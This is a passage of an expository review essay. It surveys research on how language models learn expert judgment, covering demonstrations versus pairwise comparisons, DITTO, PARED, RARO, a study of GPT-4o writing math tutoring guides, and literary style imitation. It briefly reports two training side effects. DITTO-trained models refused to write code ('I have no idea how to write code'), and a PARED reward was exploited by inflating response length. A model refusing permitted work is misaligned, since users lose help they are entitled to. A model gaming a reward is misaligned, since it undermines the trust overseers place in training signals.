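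If the model had simply learned to assert things it did not know, names and codes should have done similar harm. The researchers conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things. They prevented most of this by keeping a copy of the model from early in training and penalizing the model when its predictions drifted from the copy's. On real factual questions, this cut the loss of accuracy from about 15 points to 2 while the model still learned the new facts. On 15,000 general instruction examples, it cut the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7.

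By 2026 there was a good remedy for forgetting, but forgetting is only part of the original worry. Kaplan and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination only if the model had answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. Their experiment therefore does not show how a model responds to questions it could never answer, where it would be most likely to make up an answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence from 2024 that, on unfamiliar questions, fine-tuned models imitate the responses they saw for unfamiliar training examples. If experts answered those examples confidently, the model will tend to answer unfamiliar questions confidently too. *PRISM* (2026) still treats confident imitation beyond a model's knowledge as a problem to solve, and describes attempts to filter out unfamiliar examples or train on less definite targets.

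Comparisons between two responses the model wrote largely avoid this problem, since they don't introduce facts from outside the model. But Gekhman and colleagues note that DPO may have the same problem if its data add new knowledge, as they would if an expert had written the preferred response.

The expert cannot easily prevent the problem either, because the unfamiliar facts differ from model to model. Gekhman and colleagues queried their model 170 times per question to identify these facts, and each question had one short answer. They point out that checking longer texts would require a new method, and a handover note can contain dozens of facts.

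## Personal emails: four demonstrations against 500 comparisons

OpenAI used about 40 contractors to write and rank responses for InstructGPT. Someone who wants a model to write emails the way they do has to supply the data themselves, and is unlikely to judge thousands of pairs. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this situation called DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization). In the paper's experiment, one person supplied both the demonstrations and the comparisons, which makes it a more direct test of the two than either of OpenAI's experiments.

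### Making comparisons out of demonstrations

DITTO needs fewer than ten demonstrations. It rests on the assumption that the person who wrote them would prefer them to whatever the model writes for the same prompts. Every new response from the model then provides another comparison, with no further work by the person. The method has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the demonstrations, stopping before it memorizes them. A frozen copy of the result serves as the reference model for DPO.
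2. Have the model write new responses to the demonstrations' prompts. The main experiments used ten per prompt.
3. Rank the demonstrations above all the model's responses, and responses from later versions of the model above those from earlier versions.
4. Draw pairs from this ranking and train the model on them with DPO.
5. Go back to step 2 with the updated model.

After two updates, for example, the demonstrations rank first, then the newest version's responses, then the previous version's, and last those of the model as it was after the brief fine-tuning.

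In each batch of training data, 70 percent of the pairs compare a demonstration with a response from the current version of the model, and 20 percent compare one with a response from an earlier version. The other 10 percent contain two model responses, and the later one counts as better. With seven demonstrations, ten responses to each prompt and four rounds, training can include up to 280 different pairs that contain a demonstration.

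The pairs with older responses keep the model from returning to behavior that training has already removed. The pairs of two model responses address the risk that the model ends up reciting the few demonstrations. This could happen if a demonstration won every pair, because training would then lower the probability of all other text. Each version isn't guaranteed to be better than the last, but Shaikh and colleagues found that it tended to be.

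They measured each part's contribution by removing it and having GPT-4 judge the results. The full method won 70.1 percent of its comparisons. Without the pairs of two model responses it won 68.1 percent, and without the older responses 63.6 percent. Collecting all the model's responses before training, instead of refreshing them during training, reduced the win rate to 57.3 percent.

None of these pairs contains a new human judgment. Swamy and colleagues showed that, in a simple version of this idea, preferring the expert's response to the model's own gives the same average training step as SFT. Their proof does not cover DITTO, which trains with DPO. DPO puts more weight on pairs the model ranks wrongly, so the terms that push down the model's own responses no longer cancel out. Many of those responses also come from earlier versions of the model.

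### Matching one person's writing

The researchers first tested DITTO on existing emails and blog posts by ten students and news articles by ten other writers. For each writer, they trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on seven texts. GPT-4 then read another text by the same writer and chose which of two model-written texts was more like it. DITTO won 77 percent of its comparisons with the other methods, while SFT on the same texts won 65 percent. GPT-4 with the same texts in its prompt won 59 percent, but on the students' writing its difference from DITTO was not statistically significant.

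This benchmark measures how closely a model's writing resembles an author's. GPT-4 judged resemblance fairly well, picking the right author's text over another person's 82 percent of the time. But a model can resemble an author by learning either their judgment or their spelling quirks.

In a second study, 16 people recruited on Twitter judged emails written for them. Many were PhD students used to writing prompts. Each participant chose four email tasks. For two of the tasks, they wrote two demonstrations per task, starting from a GPT-4 draft if they liked. For the other two, they compared emails from five sources without knowing the source of each email.

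| Method | Model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | Mistral 7B | 68.8% |
| SFT on the four demonstrations | Mistral 7B | 55.5% |
| Few-shot prompting (the four demonstrations in the prompt) | GPT-4 | 51.6% |
| A prompt the participant wrote and revised | GPT-4 | 46.9% |
| Zero-shot prompting (the task alone) | GPT-4 | 27.3% |

Each method took part in 128 comparisons with the other four, so DITTO won 88 and SFT won 71. Both started from the same model and the same four emails, so the difference shows that SFT left some of the information in the emails unused. The other methods ran on GPT-4, a much stronger model with a recognizable style, so their scores reflect the choice of model as well as the kind of data.

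The prompts that participants wrote are the closest the study comes to articulated rules. GPT-4 won 60 comparisons with these prompts and 66 with the demonstrations, a difference too small to show that the demonstrations conveyed something people could not put into words. With either one, GPT-4 did far better than when given the task alone.

Much of what DITTO changed was style. GPT-4's emails used words such as "appreciate", "greatly" and "trust" more often than DITTO's, even when the prompt included the participant's own emails. But some of the demonstrations contained a judgment about what an email should do. One participant had to write to a faculty member for guidance on a mentorship application. GPT-4's draft asked for general advice on what makes an application successful. The participant replaced this with a question the recipient could answer in a line, about which of several named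 colleagues were taking students that summer. When asked for a different email about research positions, the DITTO model wrote a question about which programs were still open and when their deadlines were. A professor might well expect such emails to ask something specific, and the model seems to have applied this norm to a new case. However, this is a single example, and the researchers did not show what Mistral would have written without the training.

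More demonstrations helped, but the gains shrank after the third. DITTO also tended to gain more when an author's texts were similar, with a correlation of 0.42. This makes sense if the model has to find what the texts have in common.

As a side effect of the training, the models often refused to write programs, in one case with the words "I have no idea how to write code." On a standard coding test, the success rate of one author's model fell from 31 percent to 13 percent. The researchers prevented this by using the personal version only for suitable prompts.

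### Four emails and 500 choices

To compare the two kinds of data, one of the paper's authors wrote four emails as demonstrations and also judged 500 pairs of model responses. Two of the emails invited lab mates out for ice cream, and two told students that there would be no seminar. The emails were very informal. One contained the phrase "EYE SCREAM", and another ended "Be there or be a melted ice cream cone".

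The researchers trained Mistral 7B on the four emails with DITTO and trained other copies with ordinary DPO on up to 500 of the annotator's choices. They then compared 20 pairs of outputs from the two kinds of model. They ran the experiment with two sources of responses for the annotator to choose between.

| What the person supplied | Pairs used for training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four emails | Mostly an email against a model response (DITTO) | The standard for comparison |
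| Up to 500 choices | Two responses from the original model | No improvement relative to DITTO |
| The same four emails and up to 500 choices | Two responses from a model fine-tuned on the emails | Improved, but had not caught up with DITTO after 500 |

The original model writes polite, conventional emails. An annotator with "EYE SCREAM" in mind can pick the less stiff of two such emails, but neither is close to what they want. Because of this coverage problem, 500 such choices did not get the model to write the emails they wanted. After fine-tuning on the four emails, the model's responses had some of the informal style, so the annotator could choose the email with more of it, and the choices began to help.

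The model in the last row had also learned from the four demonstrations, so its result shows what comparisons add to demonstrations, not what they can do alone. Five hundred human choices between model responses added less than DITTO's pairs, which required no extra work from the person.

Some of this advantage may come from collecting new responses during training rather than from the demonstrations. DITTO kept collecting responses as the model changed, while the human choices covered a fixed set of pairs. In the earlier test, DITTO lost 13 points without new responses. Iterative DPO would have been a fairer comparison, with the annotator getting a new set of pairs after every hundred choices or so. The annotator might then have led the model toward the informal style in several steps.

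The experiment was also small. The only annotator was an author of the paper who knew what the researchers expected, and the experiment used a single model with 7 billion parameters. With 20 pairs of outputs, two equally good models could easily split 14 to 6 by chance. Shaikh and colleagues call the experiment a preliminary approximation.

They did not match the two kinds of data for time either, which probably favored the comparisons because the emails were so short. The four demonstrations total fewer than 250 words, while 500 choices at 30 seconds each take more than four hours. For professional work, the demonstrations could take longer. Lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of 1.9 minutes to compare two drafts, and at that rate 500 pairs would take about 16 hours. Four demonstrations at the 9.49-hour average for tasks in *GDPval* would take about 38 hours.

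The annotator's preferences, such as signing off as a melted ice cream cone, were also a matter of personal taste rather than professional judgment. The result shows that a few examples can convey a distinctive style that the model almost never produces, and a rare professional norm might be just as hard to reach by comparing the model's own responses. But a style appears in every line of an email, whereas a norm about when to include a warning may affect one sentence in some cases and none in others, so four emails would give the model little evidence of when the norm applies.

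Demonstrations can easily contain accidental errors. The prompt for the seminar emails said there would be no seminar next week, but both demonstrations tell students there is none this week. DITTO ranks these emails above every response that gets the week right.

### Who wrote the preferred response

DITTO also trains on pairwise comparisons, using the same loss as the method it was tested against, so the experiment does not show that comparisons are a poor form of feedback. The more important difference may be whether the expert wrote one of the two responses, which adds behavior from outside the model's usual range.

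An earlier experiment in *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) had a similar result. It applied DPO to two sets of paired responses. One was existing preference data, in which models had written both responses. In the other, the preferred response was a demonstration by GPT-4 and the rejected one came from the model being trained. DPO worked better on the pairs with demonstrations, both for making responses harmless and for making them helpful. But the demonstrations may have been better answers than the preferred responses in the other set, since GPT-4 was much stronger than the models being trained and fine-tuning on those preferred responses alone had hardly helped.

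Putting expert text into the pairs solves the coverage problem but also keeps the demonstration's accidental features, because DITTO always ranks the demonstration above the model's text, whatever the demonstration contains. A doctor choosing between two model-written notes, by contrast, can ignore an odd abbreviation.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

DPO on such pairs is one way to learn from the contrast between an expert's work and a model's. Another is to turn the contrast into an explicit score through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the expert's behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then train the model on that reward.

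A common version, which robotics researchers used before it reached language models, relies on a discriminator. This is a classifier that estimates whether a given response came from the expert or from the model. If $p_E(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the expert writes response $y$, the best possible discriminator gives the probability

$$D(x,y) = \frac{p_E(y \mid x)}{p_E(y \mid x) + \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

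The model receives a higher reward for responses with a higher $D$. Suppose the discriminator looks only at whether a handover note has a warning, and that experts include one in 60 percent of their notes and the model in 20 percent. $D$ is then 0.75 for a note with a warning and 0.33 for a note without one. As the model adds warnings to more of its notes, the two values get closer. When it includes them as often as the experts do, both values are 0.5 and the model gets no further reward for adding more.

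Unlike SFT, this method trains the model on its own responses, including ones that begin with a mistake no expert would make. Its weakness is that the discriminator rewards any feature that distinguishes the experts' responses from the model's. If experts use an abbreviation in 60 percent of their notes and the model uses it in 20 percent, the discriminator rewards the abbreviation exactly as much as the warning.

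Sun and van der Schaar warned in 2024 that a reward trained to tell demonstrations from model output could depend on the choice of verbs or the format of the response instead of its quality. To avoid this, they left the demonstrations out of the reward's training data. They fine-tuned the model on the demonstrations, then trained the reward to separate responses from before and after fine-tuning. Since the same model wrote both sets, they differed less in incidental ways.

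They then used this reward to pick the best of several responses from the fine-tuned model. GPT-4 preferred the picks to the model's ordinary responses in 68 percent of cases on the harmlessness task and 93 percent on the helpfulness task. When a reward model trained on human preferences was used to make the picks, the figures were 49 and 94 percent. The first reward can only reflect what fine-tuning changed in the model, so it will miss any subtle norm that fine-tuning missed.

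Other researchers explored related ideas the same year. SPIN, which Shaikh and colleagues used as a baseline, also ranked demonstrations above the model's own responses, but its designers meant it for thousands of demonstrations. Another method, AIHF, learned a reward from demonstrations and human preferences together.

### PARED: a reward with readable features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, July 2026) proposed PARED, a method that limits the discriminator's input to eight numbers per response. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, five measure how much the response is about each of five automatically detected topics, and one is the response's length. The discriminator computes a weighted sum of these numbers, their squares and the products of each pair, so anyone can read the weights to see what earns a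 reward.

Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 rather than human experts wrote the 4,000 demonstrations, half for adult users and half for children. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with a separate reward for each audience, and refitted each reward as the model's responses changed during training. The table shows how often another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, preferred Qwen's responses after training to those before it, excluding ties.

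| Training | Starting from the original model | Starting after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 79.0% | |
| DPO, with each demonstration preferred to a model response | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED added almost 7 points to SFT using the same demonstrations, so, as with DITTO, SFT had not extracted everything from them. With 500 demonstrations instead of 4,000, PARED raised the win rate from 57.9 to 65.5 percent.

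The DPO results suggest that including an expert's response in each pair may not be enough. Training on such pairs did not improve the original model and added only 3 points after SFT, which is within the margin of error. This may be because the DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other. A model can reduce the loss by making its own response less likely without making the expert's much more likely. DITTO begins with SFT, which directly raises the probability of the expert's words.

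The comparison with the plain scores is the most interesting for tacit judgment. Training the fine-tuned model to maximize helpfulness and harmlessness made it worse. PARED used the same two scores but learned from the demonstrations how to combine them with each other and with the remaining features. The demonstrations therefore seem to have contained a balance that equal weights missed, much as OpenAI's labelers learned to weigh six stated qualities against each other. But the result did not hold for a second model, Gemma 3 4B, where training on the plain scores after SFT reached 75.9 percent and PARED only 61.8 percent.

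PARED can recover only the weights of features that someone has already named, and Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot recover behavior those features do not capture. If nobody has thought to count contingencies, PARED cannot distinguish a note with the right warning from one with an irrelevant warning of the same length. The standard in the experiment had also been stated explicitly, because the researchers had prompted GPT-5.1 to be stricter and more age-appropriate with children.

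The readable weights helped the researchers find a false norm. In one run, they fitted the reward only once. Longer responses received higher rewards, and the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (word pieces), although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator usually rated the model's responses as more expert-like than the experts' own. The model beat the original in only 58.1 percent of comparisons, much less often than after SFT alone. Refitting the reward during training kept responses to about 648 tokens. Removing length from the list worked nearly as well, with a win rate of about 84 percent whether or not the researchers refitted the reward.

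A discriminator easily detects differences in length, and this causes trouble elsewhere too. Wiliński and colleagues report that VARL's developers, working on another 2026 method, found that a discriminator given whole stories exploited length and made training unstable, while one given summarized features was steadier.

### RARO: a critic that compares

Unlike PARED, RARO puts no limit on what the discriminator can consider. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) presents RARO as a way to teach models to reason in fields where no program can check the answers. It uses one language model in two roles. As the policy, the model reasons about a question and answers it. As the critic (the discriminator), it reads an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, reasons about them, and picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie.

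The critic earns 1 point for finding the expert's answer and 0 for choosing the other one. In the mathematics experiments, it earned 0.55 for a tie. A critic with a 52 percent chance of being right therefore scores higher on average by declaring a tie than by guessing. The policy earns 1 point when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. Reinforcement learning trains both roles at once. Half of the critic's practice pairs contain answers from earlier in training, because otherwise the policy could alternate between a few tricks that the critic no longer recognized.

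Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 41.3 to 36.9 percent when the critic judged one answer at a time instead of seeing both, and to 38.6 percent when it could not declare a tie. The critic therefore makes a pairwise comparison in which one answer comes from an expert, but no person makes the choice.

The table shows the main results for Qwen2.5 models. In Countdown, a model must combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a set of general math problems. For poetry, the researchers used about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation's website, had GPT-5 write a short prompt for each, and treated the original poem as the demonstration. GPT-5 also judged whether the model's poem was better than the original.

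| Task and model size | SFT | Repeated DPO | RARO | Reinforcement learning with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown accuracy, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath accuracy, 7 billion | 42.3% | 36.9% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the original, 7 billion | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | Not possible |

The repeated DPO resembles a basic DITTO. It started from the fine-tuned model and, in each of three rounds, trained it to prefer the expert's answer to a fresh response, yet it did no better than SFT on any of these tasks. Together with the DPO results from PARED, this shows that having an expert write the preferred response is not enough. DITTO differs in ways that could matter. For example, it samples ten responses per prompt, includes pairs with older responses, and was tested on a task that depends heavily on style.

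RARO's gains in mathematics can also be explained without assuming that the model knows the expert's standards better. The RARO model learned to think before answering, while the SFT model learned only to produce answers. On Countdown, the RARO model tried one combination after another, noted that each was too high or too low, and stopped when it reached 24. Allan Collins and colleagues observed that pupils who read a finished essay see none of the planning behind it. RARO lets a model find its own way to produce expert-like work, which may differ from the expert's.

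Poetry is the closest of the three tasks to tacit judgment, since the demonstrators were human poets and nobody can fully state what makes a poem good. The rise from 5.9 to 25.0 percent is large, but the judge was GPT-5, instructed to consider literary quality and fit to the prompt, so the figure measures agreement with that model rather than with poets or their readers. It also does not show which qualities improved. The paper's example includes a plan that picks out sensory details to use, which writing handbooks commonly teach.

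Although the critic explains its choices in words, Cai and colleagues report that it is still hard to extract a compact and stable set of criteria from it, and that it may prefer very different answers at different points in training. On poetry, the scores of both roles swung up and down. A critic with that much freedom could in principle learn a norm nobody has named, which PARED cannot do, but it could equally learn any other sign that a person wrote the poem. The experiment does not distinguish these possibilities.

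### Separating quality from style

One way to separate them is to stop treating everything the expert writes as good and everything the model writes as bad. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this for arithmetic, science and medical questions. When the model's reasoning led to the same final answer as the expert's, they added it to the good examples. They also made bad examples by inserting errors into the expert's reasoning. Both sets then contained text in both styles, so style alone could not distinguish good examples from bad.

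Training with the resulting reward produced better models than SFT in seven of nine combinations of model and subject, counting the best of three versions of the reward each time. The reward also responded to errors in the reasoning. When the researchers changed one number or operation in a correct arithmetic solution, the reward fell most sharply within seven tokens of the change up to 86 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent by chance.

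A handover note has no final answer to match against the expert's, so there is no simple way to decide which of the model's notes are good. Wrong numbers are easy to insert as errors, but to spoil an expert's note by removing the sentence that matters, someone would first have to know that this patient needed the withdrawal warning.

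## Math tutors: what expert replies contain that experts leave out of their rules

PARED and RARO turn experts' work into a score that a model can train on. A language model can also read the work and describe in words what the experts seem to be doing. If its description is more useful than the experts' own, the work probably contains something the experts left out of theirs. Cho, Funk and colleagues tested this on math tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*.

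### The teachers' replies and their framework

The data came from an earlier project, *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (2023), for which Wang, Zhang and colleagues collected 700 excerpts from online tutoring chats with children in first to fifth grade. Each excerpt ended with a pupil's mistake. They kept the original reply from the tutor, a novice, and asked experienced teachers to write their own. In one excerpt, a pupil thought Mike would have 10 cookies left after eating 3 of his 4. The novice called this a good try and awarded a point. The teacher also praised the try, but then suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike eats.

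The researchers also spent several months working out how teachers decide what to say. They used cognitive task analysis, which tries to uncover the decisions behind skilled work through observation and interviews. Two teachers revised novices' replies and met regularly with a researcher to discuss what they had noticed, how they wanted to react and why. Two others checked the resulting framework, which has three steps:

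1. Infer the type of error, such as a guess or a careless slip.
2. Choose a strategy, such as giving a hint or simplifying the question.
3. Identify the intention behind the strategy, such as motivating the pupil or diagnosing the mistake.

Each step offers a list of 7 to 11 options. The framework clearly helped GPT-4. Teachers who did not know the source of each reply rated how much they preferred it to the novice's, on a scale from −2 to 2. GPT-4's replies scored 0.54 without the framework, 0.95 when it received a teacher's decisions for that mistake, and 1.02 when it made the decisions itself. They scored 0.32 when the decisions were chosen at random. The teachers' own replies scored 1.26.

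### A guide written from 320 conversations

Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the excerpts, the most it could process at once, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a series of decisions. It produced an eight-step guide. For comparison, they had it write one guide without any conversations and another from the conversations but limited to three steps, like the teachers' framework.

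In the first study, GPT-4o replied to 122 new mistakes with one of these guides, the teachers' framework, or no guidance. It then scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and how human they sounded. The researchers averaged the three scores and repeated the process with ten versions of each model-written guide.

The second study tested whether the guides helped people. The final sample was 456 adults with no math tutoring experience, recruited online and randomly assigned to the same five conditions. The four groups with guidance also saw three examples of teachers' replies, with notes on how two of the steps applied. Everyone then replied to five mistakes, and GPT-4o scored their replies. The researchers compared each reply's average score for usefulness and caring with that of a teacher's reply to the same mistake.

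| Guidance | Model's replies: points above no guidance | Novices' replies: points below the teachers' |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.05 |
| Teachers' three-step framework | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o's guide, no conversations | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o's guide from conversations, any format | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o's guide from conversations, three steps | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The model's replies scored 0.246 points higher with the unrestricted guide from conversations than with the teachers' framework. In the main analysis, the guide also narrowed the gap between novices and teachers by 0.517 points more than the framework did. The simpler regression behind the table puts this difference at 0.41, give or take 0.38. These gains are modest on a 10-point scale, but the novices had only a few minutes of instruction.

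### Where the gain lay

The gain was mainly in how caring the replies were. Novices who used the guide based on conversations wrote more caring replies than those who used the teachers' framework, but their replies were not significantly more useful. GPT-4o's own replies were also more caring and sounded more human, but did not differ significantly in usefulness.

One pupil answered 99 when asked for 6 times 9 plus 2. Without guidance, GPT-4o worked through the whole calculation and gave the answer, 56. Another of its replies asked the pupil to find 6 times 9 and then add 2. Two human novices also started the calculation with 6 times 9. One opened the reply with "no, incorrect", and the other with "Nope, not quite! Let's take a look at it together." Both novices gave almost the same mathematical help, but the second was kinder.

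The conversation-based guide tells tutors to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and to end with encouragement. The teachers' framework lists encouragement and motivation only as options. The guide GPT-4o wrote without conversations also recommended a supportive tone, but only in general terms in its seventh and eighth steps, and novices who used it were about as far behind on caring as those who used the framework. About 60 percent of replies from novices with the conversation-based guide began with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40 percent from those with the guide written without conversations. Part of the advantage may therefore come from giving beginners an instruction they can follow immediately.

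The teachers could probably have put this into words. Wang and colleagues had asked them to make the novices' replies "more useful and caring", so everyone involved already took caring for granted. The teachers may not have realized that beginners needed to be told, which Harry Collins would call mismatched salience.

Praise also does little to distinguish the teachers from the original novice tutors. The researchers found the pupils' mistakes by searching for stock phrases that tutors used to flag them, including "good try", "great try" and "effort". Many of the novices' replies therefore already contained praise but lacked help with the mistake. GPT-4 also typically used phrases such as "appreciate effort" when it had no framework, and teachers rated those replies well below the ones it wrote with the expert decisions.

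A tutor also doesn't need expert replies to learn to be kind. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o two sets of general tutoring tips from a college website. With these tips, its replies scored about the same overall as with the guide from conversations, but higher on caring and lower on usefulness. In another run, where GPT-4o could search all 420 training conversations while writing the guide, the guide beat both sets of tips overall. The conversations therefore seem to have supplied something specific to teaching math, but in that respect the guide had no clear advantage over what the teachers had said in interviews.

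### Rules, replies and contrasts

This evidence compares what experts do with the rules they state. It includes no pairwise comparisons of model replies, so it cannot show that demonstrations convey more than comparisons do. It supports the narrower claim, which follows from Polanyi's work, that experts' behavior can reveal more than their explanations do.

Even that claim depends partly on format. When GPT-4o had to fit its guide into three steps, as the teachers had, its lead over their framework fell to 0.15 points for model replies, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple tests. For novices' replies, the two scored almost the same. Cho and colleagues conclude that a model needs freedom to capture the nuances of expert behavior. But the teachers might also have said more with more freedom, since they had helped build a scheme for classifying decisions and had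 not been asked to write eight instructions for a beginner.

The teachers who wrote the replies had first learned the framework's categories, practiced on 20 examples, and recorded their decisions for each mistake. Their demonstrations may therefore reflect rules that other teachers had already put into words.

Every conversation also gave GPT-4o a contrast between the novice's reply and the teacher's reply to the same mistake. Both were labeled, and GPT-4o was told to look at both. This is close to a pairwise comparison in which the preferred response is a demonstration, like most of the pairs in DITTO. The researchers did not test a guide based on the teachers' replies alone, so it is unclear how much the contrast helped, though it could have helped a lot. The cookie reply on its own suggests both praising the pupil and drawing a picture. The novice's reply beside it shows that praise is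 not what sets the teacher apart, but GPT-4o still made praise its second step.

Reward models can learn from such contrasts. *MathTutorBench* (2025) trained one on pairs of tutoring replies, and the model scored the expert's reply above the novice's 84 percent of the time. Reward models trained on general preferences did only slightly better than chance. But Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, warn that the 84 percent may overstate the model's ability, because many of the novices' replies are generic phrases such as "try again" that are easy to recognize.

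They tried a harder test, in which four people compared replies to the same mistake, most of them close in quality. After a first round, the four discussed their choices and agreed on an order of priorities:

1. Be accurate and relevant.
2. Identify the mistake.
3. Guide the pupil step by step.
4. Address the underlying misunderstanding.
5. Avoid giving away the final answer.
6. Be clear and coherent.

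A small reward model predicted human choices with 74 percent accuracy. It was trained partly on pairs that a language model had created by improving or worsening one of these qualities at a time.

The list does not include warmth. The annotators had computing degrees and were not tutors, so teachers might well have included it. But a teacher concentrating on the mathematics might also overlook a kind opening in someone else's reply, even if they would write one themselves out of habit.

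### How far to trust the scores

GPT-4o wrote the guides, wrote the replies in the first study and scored the replies in both studies. Cho and colleagues took the scoring criteria from Wang and colleagues, but added that a useful reply should help pupils correct themselves "rather than directly providing the answer". The teachers had written their replies before this change. When a pupil said that 15 minus 6 was 11, one teacher counted down from 15 to 9, which shows a method but also gives away the answer.

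Good tutors sometimes give the answer deliberately. The annotators recruited by Petukhova and Kochmar agreed that a tutor should provide the solution if the conversation shows that step-by-step help has failed. Like the norm about contingencies in handover notes, this depends on the situation. A criterion that always favors withholding the answer can penalize a tutor who correctly decides to give it.

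The teachers' replies also scored surprisingly low, 0.68 points below those GPT-4o wrote with the guide from conversations and only about 0.04 above those it wrote with no guidance. In the earlier project, teachers had clearly preferred the experts' replies to those GPT-4 wrote without guidance. The two results are not directly comparable, because GPT-4o is a later model and the earlier researchers had limited GPT-4's replies to one sentence. Still, a scorer that rates experienced teachers almost the same as an unguided model may be missing much of what the teachers know.

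To check the scoring, Cho and colleagues asked eight people with an average of 35 months' math tutoring experience to rate some of the replies. Four undergraduates rated 20 each, and four PhD students rated 40 each. The rank correlation between their scores and GPT-4o's was 0.71 overall, 0.79 for caring, 0.54 for usefulness and 0.53 for sounding human. The higher agreement on caring makes it more credible that the guide produced more caring replies. The weaker agreement on usefulness leaves more doubt about whether GPT-4o could detect subtle differences in teaching. Other models also had trouble choosing between similar replies. Petukhova and Kochmar found that three language models matched human choices between tutoring replies only 58 to 66 percent of the time, and 67 percent when combined.

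The main results held when Grok 4 Fast scored the existing replies, but they were mixed when the researchers repeated the first study using Claude models to write the guides and replies and score the replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 also did better with guides from conversations than with the teachers' framework, but for Sonnet 4.5, a guide written without any conversations worked about as well. Either Sonnet 4.5's training had already taught it how teachers respond to mistakes, or its training data included this data set, which was public before that data ended. The much weaker Claude 3 Haiku did best with the teachers' framework.

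Cho and colleagues also varied the number of conversations. With one to three, GPT-4o's replies were inconsistent and scored near or below the teachers'. With many more, its replies consistently scored above the teachers', though adding conversations eventually stopped helping. The researchers take this as evidence that the model was learning how teachers decide, since copying their style should require fewer examples. However, GPT-4o's replies also scored above the teachers' when its guide was written with no conversations, so using a few was worse than using none. This could happen if GPT-4o mistook accidental features of the first few replies for rules.

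### An experiment with equal time

A direct test of demonstrations against comparisons could use the same pupils' mistakes. Ten experienced teachers who had not seen the framework could each spend two hours writing replies to some of the mistakes and two hours choosing between pairs of replies to the others, written by the model being trained. Half would write first and half would compare first. The teachers in the earlier project took 2 to 10 minutes per item, including time to record their decisions, so 20 hours of writing would produce about 120 to 600 demonstrations. If each choice took a minute, 20 hours of judging would produce 1,200 comparisons. At the $40 an hour that Wang and colleagues paid, the teachers' time would cost $1,600.

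Researchers could test what information the data contain by having a language model write one guide from the demonstrations and another from the comparisons, in the same format. This would avoid the usual problem of using a different training algorithm for each kind of data. They could test what training can extract by fine-tuning one copy of a model on the demonstrations and using preference optimization on another, collecting fresh pairs as the second model improved. Two more conditions would address the problems with the existing study. In one, each demonstration would appear beside a model's reply, to show what the contrast adds. In the other, teachers would spend the same amount of time writing advice for beginners, in any format they liked.

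Other teachers could then judge replies to new mistakes without knowing how the model was trained. They should also record specific behaviors, such as whether the tutor gives the answer only after hints have failed, because a gain on one norm and a loss on another could cancel out in an average score.

A larger trial could measure what pupils learn. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) reports that pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic when their tutors had access to an AI assistant. If about 60 percent of pupils would master the topic anyway, the trial would need roughly 2,400 pupils per condition to reliably detect a difference of that size, so it would cost far more than the teachers' data.

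Comparisons and demonstrations should have different strengths. Models often praise a pupil's effort, so many pairs would differ on praise, and the teachers' choices could show when it is welcome. But a suggestion to draw cookies and erase them may never appear in a pair. Wang and colleagues found that teachers chose a wider variety of strategies than the models did, so demonstrations would probably introduce some that comparisons could not. The case for demonstrations would be much stronger if comparisons also failed to teach norms that the model's replies often followed and often broke, because a lack of relevant pairs could not explain that failure.

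## Literary style: models trained on an author's complete works

Novelists have already written thousands of pages that can serve as demonstrations for a model. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) used authors' complete works to teach a language model to imitate them, and trained writers judged excerpts without knowing which came from a model. The email experiment with DITTO used only four short messages and a single judge.

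### Writers and models imitate the same authors

The 50 authors included Ernest Hemingway, Virginia Woolf, Margaret Atwood, Stephen King and the Nobel laureates Han Kang and Annie Ernaux. The human competitors were 28 writers, nearly all from leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing. For each author, three of these writers each wrote an excerpt of up to 450 words. Their instructions included 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the author's style by doctoral students in English, and a detailed summary of a real passage to recreate in that style.

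GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three leading models of 2024, received the same instructions, so even the prompted models had both demonstrations and explicit rules.

The researchers also trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors by supervised fine-tuning. They bought each author's books, cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o summarize every excerpt. Each copy learned to turn the summaries back into the author's words. The researchers kept the test passage out of the training data.

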